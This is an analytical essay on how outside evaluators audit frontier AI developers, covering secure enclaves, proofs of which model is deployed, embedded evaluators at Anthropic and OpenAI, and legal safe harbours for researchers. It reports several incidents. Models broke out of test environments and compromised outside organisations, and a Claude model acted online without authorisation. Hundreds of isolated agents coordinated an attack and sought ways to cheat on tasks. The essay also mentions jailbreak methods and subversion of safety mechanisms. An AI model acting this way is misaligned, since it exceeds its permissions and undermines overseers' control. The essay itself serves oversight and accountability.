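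The developers' argument that sharing secrets raises the risk of a leak holds even if evaluators are just as secure as developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every organisation holding a secret has an independent 5% chance of leaking it in a given year. If only the developer holds it, the risk is 5%. If four evaluators also have copies, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is a strong reason not to hand out copies, but only a weak reason to stop evaluators from examining something that never leaves the developer.

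### Faults in the test environment

Evaluators can also create dangers other than leaked secrets. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 came from test environments belonging to Irregular, a security company that evaluates models. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta models had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its test environments had unintentionally allowed internet access.

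Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. It had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither company had properly checked whether this was true. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. While preparing material to share with METR, it later found a fourth in transcripts that its automated search had missed.

Irregular was less open. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) asked whether the same fault had affected other clients, and the company declined to give details because its investigation was continuing. It may have owed its clients confidentiality, but it could have said how many were affected without naming them.

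Giving evaluators narrower access would not have prevented these incidents, because a model can act through a poorly isolated environment even if the evaluator can only send the model instructions. Evaluators and developers need to agree in writing who checks the environment's connections, test them before the first run, and monitor the logs during it. They need to take the same care when a connection is deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had intentionally given it access.

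### Working on the developer's machines

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to have the evaluator work on a company machine or in a review room. The developer opens a temporary account that has only the permissions the audit requires and expires automatically. The system records which files the evaluator opens, and staff check any material the evaluator wants to take out. Charnock and colleagues list these safeguards and note that other industries use them routinely.

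METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks on some of Anthropic's internal systems in early 2026, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks on one of OpenAI's. These projects took a modest amount of evaluators' labour, three and six person-weeks. Developers also have to supply people to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have experienced staff to spare.

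Evaluators who work on-site can still remember what they saw. One remedy is what Brundage and colleagues call a clean team, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

### Running the auditor's code

An evaluator can also send code to the developer, who runs it alongside the model and returns only the permitted results. For example, an auditor could submit a lie detector for the developer to apply to the model's activations. The auditor would then receive a score for each reply without having access to the activations.

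*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested a basic form of restricted access in a small experiment. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, looked for flaws that researchers had planted in medical prediction models. It could send code that called a prediction function, but it couldn't reach the weights, the files or the network. Each call could last up to 60 seconds and return up to 20,000 characters, which limited the computing needed, but the precautions took extra work. The researchers kept every call, used a program to flag attempts to look inside the tool, and read the flagged attempts one by one. They described the tool as "a guard and not a security boundary", so it would need much stronger isolation before a developer could trust it with valuable weights.

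Even a perfectly isolated interface can leak a model through its answers. Take a simple model that predicts the log-odds of a disease from *k* measurements:

*L*(*x*) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

An auditor can work out an entire linear model with *k* measurements from *k* + 1 queries, without seeing the stored weights. Setting every measurement to 0 gives the constant term *b*, and setting one measurement to 1 and the rest to 0 gives *b* plus that measurement's weight. No such shortcut exists for a large language model, but someone with enough of its answers can train an imitation. Developers can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns, although too strict a limit would also prevent a decent audit.

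### Secure enclaves

With both of these methods, the developer can still see the evaluator's questions. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory while programs use it, can hide each side's secrets from the other. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the enclave uses this key to sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it is running. Outsiders can check the signed hash before they send any data, a step called attestation.

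In the method that Trask and colleagues describe, an evaluation runs as follows:

1. One party rents and starts the enclave. Its only special privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties check the attestation to confirm which software is running.
3. The developer uploads its encrypted model and the code to run it, and the evaluator uploads its encrypted questions and scoring code.
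4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can black out confidential parts, but the blacked-out code may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should get them.

A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute used only GPT-2, a small, old model, and five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on one Nvidia graphics processor. Its unpublished questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Google ran another test with Singapore's AI safety institute.

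Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing earlier work by Nvidia. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) estimates under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The pilot was less blind than its name suggests. An enclave protects its users from the cloud provider as long as the provider and the chipmaker don't conspire. In the pilot, that provider was Google, which owned the model and wasn't supposed to see the questions. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection because replacing it would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this. The pilot is still real progress over a contractual promise to delete the questions. An enclave at a rival cloud company would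 protect evaluators better, but Google would have to send its weights there.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported on an attack called TEE.fail that works against the latest Intel and AMD enclaves and breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. A data centre's operator has that access, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on an enclave alone to hide its questions from the operator.

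The largest models also need many processors working together, which this pilot didn't attempt. But the basic technology is already in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in enclaves, and notes that Anthropic has published its own technical approach.

### Proving which model the auditor tested

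A sealed audit is of little use to the public if the developer then deploys a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of enclaves to checking the deployed model. After the test, the enclave publishes the result with a hash of the model. When a customer later sends a question, a second enclave checks that its model matches the hash and returns the answer with a signed record that links it to the audit.

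Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a graphics processor. The researchers expected a version on suitable graphics processors to cost about five times as much as normal, but newer overhead figures suggest that this estimate was too high. Users still have to trust the maker of the hardware.

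A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust, because it shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that has to show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that matches only that model and doesn't reveal it. The bank then attaches a proof to a score, and the auditor can verify that the committed model produced that score without seeing the model.

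The obstacle is computing time. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), one system can produce such a proof in under 15 minutes for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. At 15 minutes per proof, covering a million answers would take more than 28 years on one such system. Spot checks are more realistic. If a developer used a different model for 5% of its answers, 100 random checks would take about a day and have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one of them. Spot checks work only if the developer can't predict which answers the auditor will check. Frontier models are probably still much too large for this method.

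Auditors can instead compare the deployed model's text statistically with the audited model's, which takes far fewer resources and needs no help from the developer once the auditor has trusted samples. In one set of tests described in *From Models to Services*, this method, using about ten samples per prompt, had a median detection rate of 77% across various kinds of alteration. But it can miss small changes. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) also warns that a dishonest provider might try to make a substitute model imitate the expected signal.

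None of these proofs shows that the audited model will behave as well in use as it did in the test. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a developer who knows the test data in advance can pass with a model that does badly on new data of the same kind. The developer should therefore commit to a model before the auditor chooses fresh questions.

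### Security or commercial advantage

Of the secrecy concerns about outside audits, the theft of model weights has the best available solutions. Evaluators can study a model on site or through a controlled interface without receiving a copy, and neither method depends on better cryptography. Both also weaken the objection that evaluators are easy to break into, because someone who broke in would not find the weights. Evaluators still need to protect their access keys, transcripts and notes. Developers can usually leave user data out of a test, and an auditor who does need it can read it on site.

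Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor may need to understand the same training methods that a competitor would like to copy, and an enclave can't stop the auditor from remembering them afterwards. Clean teams and limits on working for competitors reduce the risk, but developers can legitimately worry about what remains. That worry is mainly about commercial advantage, so developers shouldn't present it as a danger to the public unless the knowledge would also help someone do harm. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes companies' growing secrecy about their data and model designs to competition.

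The burden on developers' staff and launch schedules would remain even if nothing could leak, and enclaves currently add to that burden. Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a company's reputation, if worrying behaviour becomes public, as a security risk of deeper access. Audits are partly meant to uncover such behaviour, so this risk can't be a reason to restrict access.

Developers evidently share sensitive material with contractors when they need the help. Hurel and colleagues, for example, mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning the company's models open to anyone. A developer that refuses to give an evaluator similar material should be able to say which secret is at risk, how it would get out, and why the safeguards it accepts for contractors wouldn't be enough.

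## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organisation but works inside an AI developer, with access to some of its staff and internal systems. Working on the developer's own machines makes leaks less likely, but evaluators mainly want this access for what they can learn from it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss harm that happens during development, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Such tests also reveal little about the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

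Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A big bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so examiners work on its premises to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. The comparison is apt in this respect, because an AI developer also knows its own risks better than outsiders do.

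Anthropic admits that the parallel with bank examiners is imperfect, and the largest difference is in power. Examiners work for a regulator that can legally demand records and order changes, and the bank can't choose or dismiss them. An AI developer chooses its embedded evaluators, negotiates what they may see and can decline to invite them back. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, which is tolerable because the regulator can act on them. An embedded evaluator can't order changes, so limits on what it may publish reduce its influence far more than they would an examiner's.

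Examiners who have legal powers still have to use them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the US Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that evaluators can learn a lot from a short stay, but that a developer can still keep a lot out of their reach. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on OpenAI's premises with Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. They had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

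OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including the raw chain of thought, and let them talk to staff. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they used this material to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and why about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody could have done this by testing a released product, since the main model involved was, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

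The researchers couldn't query that model, as Goyal and colleagues noted. They could read what it had done but couldn't run it again under different conditions. For example, many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and an obvious experiment would be to give the same model a solvable task and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI itself says that agents in training had turned to unsanctioned message boards as early as May and that the breach of its own systems continued past 13 July,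 but both were also out of scope. The report is therefore a good account of what the agents did in one week, but readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions or should have noticed the problem in spring, which are questions a regulator would surely have asked.

The time limit also affected the quality of the work. To read the transcripts in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 a day. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

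OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text.

They also called the exercise an excellent precedent, because OpenAI let outsiders in before its own investigation had finished. On the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. These views are compatible, since early access was valuable even though a crash investigator would never let the airline decide which questions to leave out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*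 reports that METR itself thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. That investigation would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes addressed the cause.

In a second exercise at OpenAI, which overlapped with the first, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They had access to code, documentation and some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they expected greater transparency in future. Deep access to a company's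 systems evidently doesn't guarantee strong publication rights, so evaluators have to negotiate for both.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic grants access and publication rights in three tiers, which CNA describes:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
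- At the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

METR is at the third tier. In October 2026, six of its staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they covered.

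Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to the METR team. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic will still generally try to share such details when they matter enough, after an internal check. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team is kept separate from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work.

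Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights. SecureBio is at the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If Anthropic refused to approve a critical review, SecureBio would have to break either its agreement with Anthropic or its published practices, under which developers can't redact unfavourable findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

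Accenture is Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, and its specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, according to Tom's Guide. Accenture's other business with Anthropic conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which calls for embedded evaluators to have no significant business ties to the developer.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro, OpenAI gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. The four agreements differ considerably in what they allow.

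Apollo has the most detailed task. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. They all concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' safety mechanisms:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
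4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had recommended this design, proposing that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. An evaluator with a definite claim to check is less likely to produce a vague report. But the developer has to agree to the claims, and a danger the claims don't cover may get no attention.

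METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) METR will set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

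Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the review more fully than most evaluators set out theirs. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, approves the staff Transluce sends, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. If a dispute can't be settled with OpenAI's executives, Transluce can take it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

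Goodfire's agreement is the vaguest. It is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the agreement's description supports that view.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Not specified | Not specified; OpenAI approves each person | Not specified |
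| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | Not specified | Six weeks from early December | Not specified |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | Internal workings of models in training |
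| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Not specified | Researchers who can provide context | Not specified |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, open to public challenge | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | Independent publication | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models | Some findings |

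OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The most damaging restriction in the table is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. An internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues were allowed to write about it at length. But if Transluce found serious faults in the tests for a similar model, it would have to leave them out of its public report under its present terms.

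### METR's October proposal

On 14 October, METR published a proposal for how developers should let outsiders assess the risk of losing control of AI. On its website, METR divides the work into three areas. The first is alignment, which includes analysing a developer's internal incidents and asking whether training may hide evidence of worse problems. The second is control, or whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The third is how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

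Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to this. METR's team has the access to investigate all three areas, although the ban on architecture details could hinder its work on the third. OpenAI's agreements cover much less. METR's work there falls under alignment and is limited to a single training run. Apollo's four claims add to the alignment coverage and touch on control, and the provisional agreement on monitoring would cover more of control. None of the four assessors is assigned to measure how fast AI is accelerating OpenAI's research. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed.

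METR also wants outsiders to have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones. CNA reports that METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic and OpenAI both do reasonably well on openness, because their evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected the findings. The companies differ most on interviews. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR, while OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview.

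METR isn't a neutral judge of these arrangements, since it would carry out much of the work it proposes. It also published its proposal one day before Anthropic announced their agreement, so the negotiations had probably influenced both documents. But OpenAI also fell short of a similar standard that its own chief executive had set.

### Sam Altman's promise

In September 2026, Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics said the November agreements fell far short of that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

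Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. This seems a more serious gap than the lack of access to Slack. An evaluator can study a training run without reading staff messages, but a company's promises mean little if no outsider can check whether it keeps them.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access.

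The reply is a fair defence of the pilots, and the follow-up is a good sign, but the reply doesn't show that the promise was kept. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, and it has no obvious reason to understate that access. OpenAI can more plausibly claim to be meeting the pledge it signed at the White House, which didn't specify a level of access.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. That is a very high standard for voluntary arrangements, because a company that gives outsiders access to its systems will always want some say over who they are and what they examine. A better test is whether the evaluator can tell the public when the company refuses a request, as Transluce and Apollo can.

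### Whether staff will talk

Employees can tell evaluators about things nobody at the company wrote down. As Von Arx put it, they help evaluators find their blind spots. This only works if employees feel safe talking to evaluators.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved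 in METR's Hugging Face report.

Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator. Either way, other employees know that three colleagues who worked with METR lost their jobs over the handling of information, so anyone unsure what the rules allow has a good reason to keep quiet. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand and comes from a party to the dispute, though it would be surprising if nobody felt that way.

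A small change in employees' willingness to speak can greatly change an evaluator's chance of hearing about a problem. As an invented example, suppose ten employees know about a problem and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator will hear about it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator will hear about it only 40% of the time.

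OpenAI's rules for Apollo could lower the chance further. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, they have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management can hardly use that route. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* likewise reports that Apollo can suggest candidates, but Apollo can't suggest someone it has never heard of. Employees on the list at least know they have permission to talk, which has some value after the dismissals.

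Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because one person's recollection may be wrong, but a developer could abuse it by refusing to confirm anything embarrassing. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least learn that something was in dispute.

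### Six people and a large company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that Anthropic's arrangement involves too few researchers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice. Six researchers with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He has seen this problem in security audits, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and nobody knows about the rest.

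He is right that six people can't vouch for a whole company, but they can answer narrower questions, and the new teams are much larger than the earlier ones. Apollo's six people will have four months, or 24 person-months if they all work full-time, which is more than 25 times the 18 person-days the Hugging Face investigators had on site. Krell would rather have the METR team than not, and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic adds people as its models become more capable.

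Anthropic may not be able to find enough evaluators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers. Money isn't the obstacle, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If Anthropic and OpenAI both want large METR teams, they will compete for the same few people, and other developers will have to wait.

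Using several organisations would help a little. The Forum's open letter asks developers to embed evaluators with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. OpenAI has done better than Anthropic here, with four assessors working on related questions. Anthropic has given full access only to METR, so nobody else can contradict METR's judgement.

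### Knowledge and independence

Evaluators who work inside a company risk coming to see things its way. They share an office with people they like and whose help they need every day. METR has said that its need for good relationships with companies influenced what it put in an earlier report, even though it had no permanent desk at any of them when it wrote the report. Evaluators who work inside a company are also natural candidates for jobs there. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during METR's November assessment of the company. Goodfire could have become part of an AI company. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

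OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". These can reduce the influence of a possible future job, but they do little about friendship or gratitude. Rotating evaluators would probably help more, as it does with bank examiners, although each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems.

Evaluators who stay outside the company wouldn't be independent either, because they would still rely on the developer for access to its next model. They would also have far less to report. What evaluators learn by working inside seems worth the added risk to their independence, as long as they can publish unwelcome conclusions and say what they couldn't see.

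*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different worry, which would apply even to a perfectly independent team. Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check. If so, an embedded evaluator who reads everything and publishes a verdict is asking the public to trust a judgement that other experts might not share. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

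This is a strong argument against treating embedded evaluators as a replacement for disclosure by the companies, but a weaker one against having them, since they can also get evidence released. The Hugging Face report, for example, quoted agents' private reasoning and charted their activity hour by hour.

Few results have been published that could test any of this. By early December 2026 no report had appeared under OpenAI's November agreements, but Transluce was only due to start that month. Since its team moved in, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, so it doesn't show how the narrower October terms will work.

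One of those terms seals the team off from the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may make it harder to notice if the team becomes too sympathetic to Anthropic. Colleagues who have never worked at Anthropic would be the obvious people to check a draft for that bias, but they can't see the evidence behind the draft.

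## Researchers who test AI systems without an invitation

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can examine only what a developer has agreed to show them. Many other researchers open an ordinary account without asking permission, study a product already on sale and publish what they find. They have only black-box access, so they usually can't explain why a model misbehaves, and they come too late to prevent a bad release. But they decide what to look for, whereas a developer that chooses its evaluators also has a say in which questions they ask.

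Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had little reason to hire anyone to check whether its product plagiarises other people's work. The artist Reid Southen checked anyway and reported, with Gary Marcus, that it had a "visual plagiarism problem". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-wrote, says that Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Other outsiders found that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and that customers could use a company's own fine-tuning service to remove a model's safety training.

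### Suspensions, lawsuits and silence

Researchers testing whether a model gives harmful answers have to ask for them, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved and had heard mainly from researchers who went ahead despite the risk, so their evidence doesn't show how common suspensions were.

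A researcher who loses an account may lose a tool they need for all their other work. Some researchers therefore study milder problems than they otherwise would, or choose models whose weights they can download and run themselves. That is safer for the researcher, but it draws attention away from the products most people use.

Suspended users may learn little about why they lost access. In a case from October 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j about two days after the researcher posted about taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* (2026) reports that the notice gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a button to appeal, and that log4j claimed to have lost about $500. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports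 that an OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said a fix was under way. Although log4j was using the model to study a television rather than testing the model itself, a company that can mistake this work for an attack can easily make the same mistake about a researcher who deliberately tries to break its safeguards.

Researchers also worry about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue people who get round technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

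The copyright risk has shrunk since Longpre and colleagues wrote. In 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to create an exemption for AI research, partly because it thought one was unnecessary. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office thinks three common techniques don't breach section 1201 by themselves: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Researchers who break encryption to study something other than security, such as bias, probably still risk a legal claim. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

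The computer-misuse risk has changed less. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't clearly cover testing for bias or false answers, and it can't stop a company from suing. In Britain, *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that a cybersecurity bill before Parliament fell well short of the reform of the Computer Misuse Act that researchers wanted.

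Account suspension is a better-documented threat to these researchers than a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues point to legal action against conventional security researchers, but their only example involving generative AI is OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by the *New York Times*, in which it alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the lawyer Harley Geiger said that real examples of research abandoned for legal reasons would be very helpful in arguing for protection. Still, a researcher without a university's lawyers might reasonably fear even a small chance of being sued.

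A researcher who reports a flaw in an AI system may get no answer. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) gives no figures, but it describes researchers who email a developer about a flaw and never hear back, and others who announce flaws on social media to shame the company. Neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from legal action and loss of access. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two separate promises.

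The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it. In return, researchers would have to respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith. The promise covers only civil claims by that company, so it can't protect a researcher who generates illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, from prosecution.

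The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, explain and review suspensions, and restore the account of any good-faith researcher it had suspended. This promise is harder to keep than a promise not to sue, because a company can investigate for months before deciding whether to sue but may have to decide within minutes whether to block an account that seems dangerous.

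Longpre and colleagues compared what seven companies offered in early 2024:

| Company | Promise not to sue | Reasons given to blocked users | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta as sole judge of good faith | No | No |
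| Google | None | General reasons | No |
| Inflection | None | General reasons | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress tests if the tester reported harmful results | No | No |

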